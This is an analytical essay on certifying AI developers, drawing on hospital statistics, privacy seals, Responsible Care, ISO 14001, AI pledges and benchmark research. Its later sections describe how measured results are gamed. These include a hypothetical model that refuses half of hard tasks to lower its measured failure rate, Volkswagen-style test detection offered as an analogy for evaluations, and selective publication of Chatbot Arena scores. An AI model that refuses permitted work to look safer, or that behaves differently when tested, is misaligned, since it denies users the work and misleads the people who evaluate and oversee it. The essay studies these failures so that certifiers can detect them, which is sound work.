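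The table shows that surgery has no single crossover number. Observed deaths got more weight for pancreatic operations (0.22) than for aneurysm repairs (0.15), even though there were less than a quarter as many pancreatic cases. Pancreatic surgery is more dangerous, and its death rates differ much more between hospitals even after accounting for volume, so each case is more informative. A certifier of AI developers would likewise need a separate k for each kind of failure.

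### What else belongs in the prediction

Volume is a fact about a hospital's structure rather than a check on its practice, and it predicts deaths unusually well for some operations. It explained 69% of the real differences in deaths from pancreatic surgery. Checks on practice did far worse in a later test, by Dimick, Staiger and colleagues (2012), in *Composite Measures for Rating Hospital Quality with Major Surgery*. For five operations, the practice scores that Medicare published on its Hospital Compare website forecast only 2% to 5% of the real differences in deaths over the next two years. (Three of the paper's authors have a stake in a company that sells software for assessing hospitals.)

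Results on related work can be a better guide than either the proxy or the track record on the task itself. Staiger, Dimick and colleagues (2009), in *Empirically Derived Composite Measures of Surgical Performance*, tried to forecast differences in hospitals' death rates from aortic valve replacement. Volume alone forecast 9% of the differences, past valve deaths alone 32%, and the two together 34%. When they added volume and deaths for other heart operations, this rose to 70%. In the resulting measure, the average hospital's bypass surgery deaths got a weight of 0.29 and its valve replacement deaths 0.12. Bypass deaths got more weight because the operation is much more common, which makes its death rates more reliable, and because hospitals that are good at one operation are usually good at the other.

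This may be the most useful finding in the surgical research for an AI certifier. A developer with few tests on one kind of task may have thousands on a similar kind, and those results could predict more than another review of its policies. But someone has to check that results on one kind predict results on the other, since Google's newest models did well against prompt injection but not on cheating. More inputs aren't always better. When Staiger and colleagues added unrelated operations, staffing and complications, the forecasts got slightly worse.

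The prediction also has to be right on average for the group it covers. Hospital Compare used a similar weighting for heart attacks, but it pulled every hospital's death rate toward the same national average, whatever the hospital's size. Small hospitals have little data, so nearly all of them came out as average. In *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, George, Ročková and colleagues (2015) ask whether this was "a discovery or an assumption" and conclude that it was a mistake. No single small hospital had enough patients to show that its forecast was wrong, but small hospitals as a group clearly had a higher death rate than average. Their revised models predict a hospital's death rate partly from its volume, staffing and ability to perform heart procedures.

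A certifier could easily make the same mistake with new developers. If it assumes that a company without a record is average, and new companies as a group do worse, it will be too generous to them. George and colleagues' check is simple to copy. The certifier adds up its forecasts for a whole group and compares the total with the group's later results. For example, if it forecasts a 1.5% failure rate for every developer that passes its audit, about 1.5% of all their later test runs should fail.

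### Solving the case of A and B

The case of developers A and B needs some numbers, which are again invented. Developers' systems fail on 2% of tasks on average, and the standard deviation between developers is 1 percentage point. The audit has an R² of 0.25, which would be a good result for a check on practice. Half of all developers pass it. Those that pass fail on 1.5% of tasks on average, and those that don't pass fail on 2.5%. (The predicted rates therefore have a variance of 0.25, a quarter of the total variance of 1.)

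Developer A passed and has no record, so the best estimate of its failure rate is 1.5%. Developer B didn't pass, so the estimate for B starts at 2.5%, and its test results then pull that estimate up or down. The audit leaves a variance of 0.75 squared percentage points unexplained, or 0.000075 when rates are written as fractions. The chance variance of one test is 0.025 × 0.975 for a developer with a rate of exactly 2.5%. Averaged over all the developers that fail the audit, whose true rates vary, it is slightly lower, at 0.0243. Then

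k = 0.0243 / 0.000075 = 324.

So the certifier learns as much about B from the failed audit as it would from 324 earlier tests with about eight failures. For a developer that passes, k is only 196, because chance causes less variation when failures are rarer. Across all developers, k averages 260.

Whether B's record "outweighs" the audit can now mean any of three things, and each has a different answer.

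**After about 65 tests, the record alone forecasts better than the audit alone.** The audit predicts 25% of the real differences between developers. A record of n tests predicts a share equal to its reliability, here n / (n + 195), if the certifier discounts it properly by pulling it toward the overall average of 2%. This share reaches 25% at 65 tests. A certifier that takes observed rates at face value needs 260 tests because it mistakes luck for quality. In practice, Dimick and colleagues found in 2012 that bypass deaths could forecast 38% of later differences with discounting, compared with 27% without it.

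**For a certifier that uses both kinds of evidence, B's record gets half the weight after about 324 observations.** This crossover number is larger than 65 because the certifier is no longer choosing between the audit and the record, and it should keep using the audit even after the record becomes the better of the two. The number 324 doesn't show that the audit is very informative. If the audit predicted nothing, the certifier would pull B's rate toward the overall average instead, and k would still be 195.

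**B overtakes A, after about 648 observations.** This is what a buyer choosing between the two wants to know. Suppose B fails on 1% of its tests. Its estimated rate falls below A's 1.5% when

w × 1% + (1 − w) × 2.5% < 1.5%,

which requires w to be more than two thirds, and so n to be more than 2k, or 648. At that point B has had six or seven failures.

The number of tests that B needs depends heavily on how good its results are:

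| B's observed failure rate | Tests needed to overtake A |
|---|---|
| 0% | 216 |
| 0.5% | 324 |
| 1% | 648 |
| 1.25% | 1,296 |
| 1.5% or more | Never |

B has to do better than A's predicted rate to overtake A, because the failed audit always carries some weight. If B's true rate is 1%, it has only about an even chance of being ahead after 648 tests, and it would need around 1,250 tests for an 80% chance.

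The two developers still differ when their estimates are equal, because the certifier knows much more about B. Under the usual statistical model for failure rates, the chance that the true rate is above 3% is about 6% for A and about 0.1% for B. A buyer that mainly wants to avoid a very bad supplier should therefore switch to B well before 648 tests, while one that cares only about the average number of failures should wait until then.

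An older insurance rule would give B's record much less weight. OpenActTexts describes how actuaries give a record full weight once it contains enough claims to estimate the rate precisely, and partial weight below that. If they want the number of claims to be within 5% of its expected value 95% of the time, full weight takes about 1,537 claims. B's six or seven failures would earn its record a weight of around 6%, compared with 67% under the formula above. The older rule considers only the record's precision, but a certifier also has to consider how imprecise the alternative is, and an audit with an R² of 0.25 is quite imprecise.

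### How the answers change

All these numbers depend on the assumed R² and spread between developers. The next table varies them one at a time and keeps the average failure rate at 2% and B's observed rate at 1%.

| Standard deviation between developers | R² of the audit | Record alone beats audit alone | Record gets half the weight for B | B overtakes A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.06 | 12 | 232 | 151 |
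| 1 point | 0.25 | 65 | 324 | 648 |
| 1 point | 0.50 | 195 | 526 | 2,539 |
| 0.5 points | 0.25 | 261 | 1,172 | 781 |
| 2 points | 0.25 | 16 | 96 | Never |

If the audit is as weak as the measures of heart-attack care, B needs only 151 tests to overtake A. B's record then has less than 40% of the weight, but the predicted rates are so close together (1.8% and 2.2%) that a modest record can reverse the order. With an R² of 0.5, which would be extraordinary for a check on practice, B needs more than 2,500 tests. The number of tests at which the record gets half the weight changes much less, from 232 to 526, so a certifier that looked only at that number would underestimate how much the quality of the audit matters to B.

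In the last row, where developers differ a lot, B's record gets half the weight after only 96 tests. B still never overtakes A, because the audit also separates developers more widely in this case. Those that pass have an average failure rate of 1%, which B's record can match but not beat. If B had failed on only 0.5% of its tests, it would overtake A after about 384 tests.

The crossover number k rises steeply as failures become rarer. If developers differ by half the average rate, as in the main example, and R² stays at 0.25, k is about 5.3 divided by the average failure rate. For a failure that happens once in 10,000 tasks, k is about 53,000, and for one in a million it is about 5.3 million. For catastrophes, then, the predicted rate keeps nearly all the weight however poor the proxy is. With a useless proxy, the certifier would be predicting the same average rate for every developer,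 so the heavy weight isn't evidence in favour of the proxy.

B's 648 observations also have to be independent. If runs of the same model have a correlation of even 0.01, B would need 10,000 runs on each of seven models to get the equivalent of 648 independent observations. When the certificate covers a single existing model, the certifier can collect enough observations in an afternoon, although the relevant spread is then the spread between models.

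### Neither number is known for AI

The R² of an audit of AI developers and the spread between developers' true failure rates on a common set of tasks are both unknown, but they can be estimated. The *Technical Appendix* to the study of valve replacement compares each hospital's observed death rate with its predicted rate, takes the variance of the gaps, and subtracts the part that chance would produce. For example, suppose assessors test each developer 1,000 times, and the gaps between observed and predicted failure rates have a variance of 0.95 squared percentage points. Chance accounts for about 0.20 of that, leaving 0.75 as the unexplained variance between developers.

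The valve study had about 1,000 hospitals, but there are far fewer AI developers from which to estimate the spread in failure rates. Suppose a certifier knew the true failure rates of six developers exactly and found a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. If developers' rates follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the real spread would run from about 0.6 to 2.5 points. With an average failure rate of 2% and no proxy, the crossover number could be anywhere from about 30 to about 500.

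The choice of statistical method adds to the uncertainty when records are short. Nieser and Harris (2024), in *Comparing methods for assessing the reliability of health care quality measures*, applied 14 methods to the same data from 141 medical centres for American veterans. One measure was whether patients at high risk of suicide had a safety plan. When they cut the data to a median of 23 patients per centre, the estimates of this measure's reliability ranged from 0.35 to 0.62, which correspond to crossover numbers of roughly 43 and 14.

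Actuaries who can't estimate k sometimes choose it by judgement, according to OpenActTexts. A small k lets the estimate respond quickly to new results, and a large one keeps it stable. For now, an AI certifier would also have to use judgement, but it can try several plausible values and see whether the decision changes. If B fails on 1% of 5,000 independent tests, it beats A in the first four rows of the table above, so the certifier doesn't need to know which of those rows is right. With 300 tests, B wins only if the audit is nearly worthless, so the decision depends on the certifier's guess about R².

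## How memberships and other proxies are gamed

A proxy's R² can fall once developers know that a certificate depends on it, because companies that never cared about a practice then have a reason to adopt it for show. This is called gaming, or raising a score without raising the quality it stands for. Transparency memberships are especially easy to game because a developer gets one by joining an association or signing a pledge to disclose information or follow good practice, and signing can take an afternoon.

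### When a badge separates good from bad

The economist Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how a badge can be informative even if earning it improves nobody. A degree can show employers that a worker is able, for example, provided that getting it costs less able workers more time and effort. For AI developers, let b be what the badge is worth to a company, and let c_good and c_bad be what it costs a good developer and a bad one to get it. Only good developers will want the badge if

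c_good < b < c_bad.

Suppose the badge brings in $1 million a year in extra sales and requires a developer to test every model thoroughly and fix what it finds. A good developer already does most of this, so its extra cost might be $200,000. A bad one would have to hire a team and delay its releases, which would cost it $3 million, so it won't apply. If the badge requires only a signature and a $50,000 fee, both will get it. A higher fee wouldn't help much, because good and bad developers would pay the same amount. It would mainly keep out small companies.

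A bad developer can also sign up and ignore the rules. It then pays the fee, f, and risks a loss, L, such as the customers who would leave if the association publicly expelled it. If q is the chance that somebody catches it in a given year, cheating pays whenever

b > f + qL.

With the $50,000 fee and a possible loss of $5 million, the association would have to catch at least 19% of cheats every year to deter them.

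A badge can lose most of its value well before every bad developer has it. In the example of developers A and B, those that passed an honest audit failed on 1.5% of tasks on average, and those that didn't pass failed on 2.5%. Call these developers good and bad, and suppose there are equal numbers of each. If all the good ones and three in five of the bad ones obtain a badge, there are six bad badge holders for every ten good ones, and the holders' average failure rate is

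(10 × 1.5% + 6 × 2.5%) / 16 = 1.875%.

A rise from 1.5% to about 1.9% sounds mild, but it cuts the badge's R² from 0.25 to 0.06, the same as for the measures of heart-attack care. It also makes A's badge less impressive. Developer B, which has no badge but fails on only 1% of its tests, then needs far fewer tests to overtake A:

| Share of bad developers with the badge | Badge holders' average failure rate | R² of the badge | Tests B needs to overtake A |
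|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50% | 0.25 | 648 |
| 1 in 5 | 1.67% | 0.17 | 405 |
| 3 in 5 | 1.88% | 0.06 | 231 |
| 9 in 10 | 1.97% | 0.01 | 175 |

A badge is misleading if bad developers are more likely than good ones to get it, because its holders are then worse, on average, than other developers. This can easily happen, since a company with a bad reputation has more to gain from looking respectable.

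Firms with a badge can perform worse than expected because weak firms join (adverse selection) or because members make less effort after joining (moral hazard). A certifier needs to know which is happening, because stricter entry checks help against weak applicants but don't stop members from reducing their effort later.

### Poor firms joining: TRUSTe

In the early 2000s, websites could pay an American organisation called TRUSTe for a privacy seal to show their visitors. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) used automated tests of about half a million popular sites to check whether those with the seal deserved more trust than others. The tests gave each site a fresh email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed its downloads on a separate virtual computer to look for spyware. Edelman was on the advisory board of SiteAdvisor, the company that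 ran the tests.

Of 924 certified sites, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of uncertified sites. The difference remained significant when Edelman controlled for the sites' popularity, and when he compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which can fail such tests in more ways. One certified company, Direct Revenue, made advertising software that reinstalled itself disguised as a printer driver.

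An untrustworthy site could get TRUSTe's privacy seal almost as easily as a trustworthy one. TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on sites' descriptions of their own practices. It revoked only two certificates in ten years. From January 2003 it received 3,416 complaints and concluded that none of them required a site to change anything. In 2004 it cleared Gratis Internet, which, according to the New York attorney general, had sold 7.2 million users' personal details despite promising not to.

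TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. This is a weak answer because the seal is informative only if the rejected sites were worse than the accepted ones, and an untrustworthy site can reword its privacy policy as easily as any other. A better defence is that SiteAdvisor's tests covered behaviour that TRUSTe's rules did not, such as sending users hundreds of emails a week. But visitors probably read the seal as a general sign of honesty, and a certifier of AI developers should expect buyers to read its badge the same way.

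The seal also got worse over time. Judged by the same tests, none of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of its members in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. Edelman had no test results from the earlier years, so this comparison assumes that sites' behaviour hadn't changed. A likely explanation is that respectable companies joined first and gave the seal a good reputation, which later members could exploit. Careful developers could also be the first to sign up for a new AI certificate, in which case a certifier that measures the R² in the first year will get a misleadingly high figure.

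A stricter rival, the Better Business Bureau's privacy seal, did better. It required membership of a local bureau and a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample (1.0%) were untrustworthy, though with so few sites the difference from 2.5% could be due to chance. The scheme was also slow, with a backlog and only 631 certificates issued, and it eventually closed to new applicants.

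### Members slackening: Responsible Care

The American chemical industry's main trade association created Responsible Care in 1989, when the industry's reputation was still suffering from the 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Members had to follow six codes containing more than 100 practices in total. The codes set no limits on pollution, and companies chose their own targets. A company could in principle meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year.

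King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's reported emissions by toxicity and compared them with those expected of a plant of the same size in the same branch of the industry. Responsible Care members were dirtier than comparable non-members. There is only weak evidence that the programme attracted polluters, as TRUSTe seems to have attracted untrustworthy sites. The association imposed the programme on all its members, so most of the companies in it in 1990 had not joined to get the badge, and those that joined or left later looked much like the rest. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully, which would make them look dirtier than they were. Honest disclosure of incidents can make AI developers look worse in the same way.

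The evidence that members slackened is stronger. King and Lenox found that members' emissions, relative to their branch of the industry, improved more slowly than non-members'. The difference was no longer significant when they compared each company only with itself over time, but few companies joined or left, so that method could easily miss a real effect. Meanwhile, the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so a certifier that looked only at members would have seen a large improvement and might have credited the programme.

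Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001, and tried harder to separate the effect of membership from the kind of company that joins. Their method relies on companies joining as a whole while each plant pollutes separately. If local rules force a company to clean up its plant in New Jersey, membership becomes cheaper for the company, but those rules have no direct effect on its plant in Louisiana. Any change in the Louisiana plant's pollution associated with this added incentive to join should therefore be due to membership. The method fails if cleaner technology spreads from one plant to the other.

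They estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to nearly four years of that decline. The exact figure is somewhat uncertain, because in an earlier draft, with a somewhat smaller sample, they found no average reduction in pollution per employee and an increase of 7% to 9% in air pollution under some methods. Neither version showed the improvement that the programme promised.

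A plausible reason is that membership works like insurance. A member accused of polluting can point to its membership as evidence that it follows accepted practice. If campaigners and regulators then leave it alone, it has less reason to spend money on cleaning up. An AI company could likewise have less reason to improve safety if journalists and buyers asked it fewer questions because it belonged to a safety association.

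The main evidence in the programme's favour comes from accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimate that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a cut of 69%. A simpler method that matched similar plants put the benefit at 0.66 accidents, which would still be worthwhile. The results for accidents may differ from those for pollution because an explosion damages the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms neighbours. If so, membership is more likely to reduce failures that hurt a developer itself, such as an agent deleting customers' files, than failures that mainly hurt other people.

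### Adding outside audits

Critics had faulted Responsible Care for relying on self-assessment, and from 2005 members had to obtain certification from an outside auditor. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' plants with others before and after the change, using 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, and found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same period.

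These results are disappointing for anyone who hopes that auditors can make a weak programme effective, though they don't prove that the audits had no effect. The auditors could confirm that a company had a plan for reducing waste and was following it, but an accurate audit changed nothing if the plan targeted the wrong waste or aimed too low. Cihon and colleagues call this means-ends decoupling.

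Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology has similar doubts about outside evaluators in AI companies. Quoted in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), she warns of evaluations becoming a "checkbox exercise". She wants companies to be required to fix the problems that evaluators find, and measurement standards to judge them by. The results from the chemical industry suggest that she is right to ask for more than an audit.

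### A programme that worked: ISO 14001

ISO 14001 is a standard for environmental management, similar in form to the AI standard ISO 42001. A factory must review its effect on the environment, write a plan, assign responsibilities and correct problems. Setting this up and having it audited costs from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per site, and the auditors return every year.

Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, examined 3,709 American factories subject to clean air laws, of which 151 had the certificate by the end of 2001. They estimate that certification reduced the time a factory spent in breach of those laws by about 25 days a year. The raw difference was only about four days, with certified factories in breach 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%. The rest of the estimate comes from a statistical adjustment for which factories chose to apply, so its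 size depends on assumptions about their motives, though several other methods also gave results in the certificate's favour.

The pattern of applications partly fits Spence's condition. Factories that were always in breach rarely applied, perhaps because meeting the standard would have cost them too much. But factories that were never in breach rarely applied either, and may have felt they had nothing to prove. The typical applicant had a mixed record and some room to improve. An AI certifier that attracted similar developers could do a lot of good while its badge remained a poor guide to which developers were best.

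Other research on ISO 14001 is mostly favourable. In *Covenants with weak swords* (2005), Potoski and Prakash report that certified factories also cut their emissions more than others did. In *ISO 14001, EMAS and environmental performance* (2020), Erauskin-Tolosa, Zubeltzu-Jaka and colleagues combined 53 studies of ISO 14001 and a European equivalent and found a positive effect that was stronger where companies had held the certificate for longer. But *The impact of ISO 14001 on corporate environmental performance* compared 66 Swedish firms that had an environmental management system with 50 that didn't, and found no significant difference in how fast the two groups improved over 12 years in any of six areas. With so few firms, it could have missed a modest benefit.

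It isn't clear why ISO 14001 succeeded where Responsible Care mostly failed. Potoski and Prakash think outside audits prevented shirking, but adding audits to Responsible Care had no measurable effect. ISO 14001 is also no harsher on members that do badly, and it doesn't require a factory to show that its compliance has improved. It may have succeeded because it certifies a management system that lists a factory's legal duties and checks them regularly. Such a system should be good at preventing breaches of the law, especially when government inspectors are also looking for them. An AI company's management system might likewise be good at ensuring that every required test takes place, without making the models behave much better.

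### What AI memberships require

Membership in the Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing a certifier has to a badge for leading developers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. According to its founding announcement, a member must develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and be willing to contribute to the forum's work. Having a frontier model is by far the most expensive condition. It costs a careless company at least as much as a careful one, but it shows that a company is rich rather than careful. The other conditions set no maximum failure rate and don't require an outside audit.

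The forum may still be useful, because its members agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and threats, which could make all of their models safer. That would be a reason to encourage companies to join, but not to expect members to have better results than non-members, especially if the forum publishes its findings.

Several large technology companies founded the Partnership on AI in 2016. Its partners also include universities, charities and news organisations, and they endorse a set of broad principles. Access Now, a digital rights group, left in 2020, complaining that it had seen no evidence that the partnership had changed its corporate members' attitudes. Because such different organisations can join, a certifier learns very little about a developer from its membership.

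Signing a public pledge is even easier. The difficulty comes later, if the company has to keep its word or suffers for breaking it. A pledge can therefore separate good developers from bad only if somebody checks whether companies keep it, and few people have checked systematically.

### Whether signatories kept their promises

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and a year later nine more companies had signed up. The commitments included testing models before release and protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) graded all 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept their commitments. OpenAI got the highest score, 83%, but the average was a little over half. For protecting weights, the average was 17%,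 and 11 companies scored zero.

Those zeros probably exaggerate the problem, because a company that guards its weights carefully has good reasons not to describe how. The study also didn't compare signatories with companies that didn't sign, so it can't show whether signing changed anything. Still, a signature reveals little about a company, since the one that scored 83% and others that scored far below half all signed the same pledge.

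The promises made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 are easier to check. Sixteen companies, and later 20, agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. Twelve of the 20 had published one by the end of 2025. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before Seoul, so the pledge may well have encouraged the others. But eight companies kept the credit for signing without publishing a framework, and there was no penalty for missing the deadline.

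Some companies kept the promise only in a narrow sense. xAI, for example, met the deadline with a draft that applied to unspecified future models. The 12 frameworks' scores for involving external auditors range from 0% to 90%, which suggests that their quality varies widely. A certifier that checked only whether a framework existed would treat all 12 the same.

It is hard to show that a company has broken a vague promise. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments because it had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it had kept the commitments. They called for transparency but set no deadline for reporting on each model, so both sides had a case. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees the White House accord of September 2026 as a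 path to self-regulation. That accord at least has some dates that outsiders can check.

### Transparency scores

A score can be more informative than a membership because it can take more than two values. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from December 2025, rates 13 companies' disclosures on 100 indicators. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

Membership of the Frontier Model Forum doesn't predict these transparency scores, although an association might be expected to improve transparency. The index covers five of the forum's members, with scores of 46 for Anthropic, 41 for Google, 39 for Amazon, 35 for OpenAI and 31 for Meta. Their average is 38, slightly below the average of 42 for the other eight companies. The index suggests that the members want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but have little reason to lead.

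### Signs of gaming

A very high pass rate is the easiest warning sign to spot. If a share p of developers pass, and they fail on 1 percentage point fewer tasks than the rest, the badge explains a variance of p(1 − p), in squared percentage points. With a total variance of 1, as in the example of A and B, the R² is 0.25 if half of developers pass but less than 0.05 if 95% do. A high pass rate doesn't prove gaming, since the applicants may all be good or may keep improving until they pass.

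One way to test whether a certification scheme can reject anybody is to send it an applicant that deserves to fail. The US Government Accountability Office did this to Energy Star, a government label for efficient appliances. It submitted 20 invented products, and 15 got the label, including a petrol-powered alarm clock (*Energy Star Program*, 2010). An AI certifier could test its own assessors by giving them seriously flawed records from a fictitious developer.

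Another sign is that members are rarely or never expelled. Responsible Care had not expelled any member for breaking its codes by the time of King and Lenox's study. TRUSTe had well over 1,000 members in most years, and 2% to 3% of them were untrustworthy by Edelman's measure. Even if both of TRUSTe's revocations hit such sites, an untrustworthy site had only roughly a 1% chance of losing its seal in any year. At that rate, the association in the earlier example could deter cheats only if expulsion cost them about $95 million, or 100 times what they earn from the badge in a year after the fee.

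The most direct evidence of gaming is a score that rises while results stay the same, so a certifier needs figures for both. The Transparency Index's average rose from 37 to 58 between October 2023 and May 2024, after companies were first asked to submit reports on themselves. Much of the rise came from real disclosure, so it would be unfair to call it gaming, but it doesn't show that the models became safer over those seven months. To find out, a certifier would have to run the same tests on members' models each year. It would also have to test non-members' models, because members can improve a lot and still fall behind non-members, as happened in the chemical industry.

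### Remedies and their costs

Expelling members that break the rules deters cheating, provided that the association catches enough of them. The nuclear industry shows that this can work. King and Lenox report that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an association of American nuclear companies, twice passed its critical assessments of a member to the government regulator, and that in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. This fits a pattern that Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* describes, in which effective programmes use the threat of regulation, or pressure from campaign groups, to discipline their members.

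Expulsion also hurts the association, which loses a fee and any influence it had over the member. For a body with six members, expelling one would be a crisis. Competition law can also limit how harshly rivals punish each other. Members may hide their mistakes if admitting them could lead to expulsion. Lighter penalties for problems that a company reports and fixes would reduce that risk, but they might also make companies less careful. About half of US states give such protection to firms that find violations in their own audits, and Potoski and Prakash found worse compliance in those states. They couldn't tell whether the protection caused the worse compliance or was a response to it.

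Unannounced checks make it harder for a developer to look compliant only for the assessment. Suppose a developer skips the required safety review for 20% of its model updates, and an assessor picks ten past updates at random and asks for the records. The chance of finding at least one missing review is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If the developer knew in advance which ten the assessor would pick, it could have those records ready, and the chance would be close to zero. The drawbacks are disruption, more of the assessor's time, and the need for access to confidential work at short notice, which a company may refuse anyone it doesn't already trust.

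The evidence from hospitals is less encouraging than this arithmetic. *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys* (Ehlers et al., 2017), a randomised trial at 23 Danish hospitals, found that surprise inspections were no better than announced ones at finding problems. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) found that 7.03% of patients admitted during a surprise inspection died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the weeks before and after. The difference is small, but it suggests that staff take more care while inspectors are present. An assessor of AI developers should therefore rely more on records from before the visit than on what staff do during it.

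Regularly changing the criteria stops developers from preparing only for the questions they expect. A certifier could write 60 criteria and draw 20 at random for each audit after the developer's work is finished, so that neglecting any of the 60 would be risky. But writing good criteria is expensive, and different developers would face different questions, which could make a failed audit hard to defend. New criteria also make scores hard to compare with earlier ones, as happened with the Transparency Index in 2025. Keeping perhaps half of the criteria fixed and rotating the rest would keep scores partly comparable, though developers would then know which half to prepare for.

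## How measured results and their assessors go wrong

Companies can game test results as well as badges. A developer can lower its measured failure rate by improving its systems, but also by neglecting whatever nobody tests, choosing easier cases, leaving out bad runs or hiring a lax assessor. Developer B's case has this weakness because it rests on test results, even though that basis makes it look stronger once bad developers can easily get a badge.

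### Effort goes where the tests are

Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, asked how an employer should pay someone when it can measure only some of that person's tasks. A bonus for the measured tasks makes the person work harder on them, but it also means giving up bonus pay to spend time on anything else. Paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, for example, gives teachers a reason to drill pupils for the test and neglect creative thinking. When the neglected tasks matter enough, the employer may do better to pay a flat salary.

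Here is an invented example with two tasks. A developer has 100 engineer-months a year to spend on reducing failures in programming and in medical advice, which its customers use equally often. For each task, the failure rate in percent is 100 divided by the months spent on it. A developer that cares equally about both spends 50 months on each and fails on 2% of tasks of either kind. Then a certifier starts testing programming only, so that each programming failure costs the developer four times as much as a medical one. The developer now chooses the number of months for programming, x, to minimise

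4 × 100/x + 100/(100 − x).

The minimum is where x/(100 − x) = √4 = 2, so about 67 months go to programming and 33 to medicine. Programming failures fall to 1.5% and medical failures rise to 3%. The certifier sees a 25% improvement, while the average failure rate for customers rises from 2% to 2.25%.

This result depends on the two tasks competing for the same engineers. If the certificate leads the developer to spend 120 months instead of 100, divided in the same proportion, the average falls to about 1.9%, though medical advice is still worse than before. Some work also helps with both tasks. For instance, training a model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the information would probably reduce failures in programming and in medicine. The argument therefore supports testing many kinds of failure and being careful about offering large rewards for a low rate on one of them.

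### Surgeons who choose their patients

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates after heart bypass surgery. They adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons could still lower their published rate by declining patients who looked worse than their records suggested.

*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly patients in those two states with patients elsewhere, before and after the report cards appeared. The study included everyone admitted to hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery, because hospitals can choose whom to operate on but have little control over who has a heart attack. It found that surgeons in the two states shifted towards healthier patients. The report cards also helped match sicker patients with hospitals suited to treating them. Overall, though, spending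 rose and patients' health got worse, especially among the sickest. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

Other researchers judged New York's programme more favourably. Peterson and colleagues (1998) found that deaths within 30 days of bypass surgery fell by 33% among the state's elderly patients between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationally. But the death rate after surgery falls both when surgeons get better and when they avoid the sickest patients. The study of all heart attack patients is more convincing on this point, because it still counts the patients surgeons avoid.

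An AI developer can lower its model's measured failure rate by having the model refuse hard tasks. Suppose a model fails on 1% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, and a fifth of all tasks are hard. It fails on 2.8% of tasks overall. If it starts refusing half of the hard tasks, it fails on 2.0% of the tasks it completes, although it has not improved at any of them. An assessor can prevent this by giving every developer's model the same tasks and reporting refusals next to failures.

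### Cars that were clean only in the laboratory

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting its diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

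The laboratories had measured the emissions of Volkswagen's cars correctly, and more laboratory tests would only have produced more good results. By the rule of three, 3,000 tests without a failure indicate a failure rate below about 1 in 1,000, but only if the failure could have occurred in each test. Volkswagen's failure could not occur in the laboratory tests, so they provided no evidence of how often it occurred elsewhere.

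Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by using portable instruments to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens had met the emissions limit in the laboratory but far exceeded it on the road. An AI certifier similarly needs some evidence from real use to compare with its test results, even if the real cases are fewer and messier.

### Picking the best score

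Many AI developers advertise their scores on public benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks or comparisons. One of the best known is Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large developers could privately test several versions of a model there and publish only the result they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The same few companies also received far more of the Arena's data than others did, and the paper estimates that training on such data could raise a model's score on similar questions by as much as 112%.

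Several of the people who wrote the paper worked for Cohere, whose models compete in the same ranking. The Arena's operators disputed the findings and replied that it isn't unfair to one developer if another chooses to submit more models. That is a reasonable reply about fairness, since any developer may be free to submit many versions, but it doesn't help a buyer who sees one score and doesn't know how many others there were.

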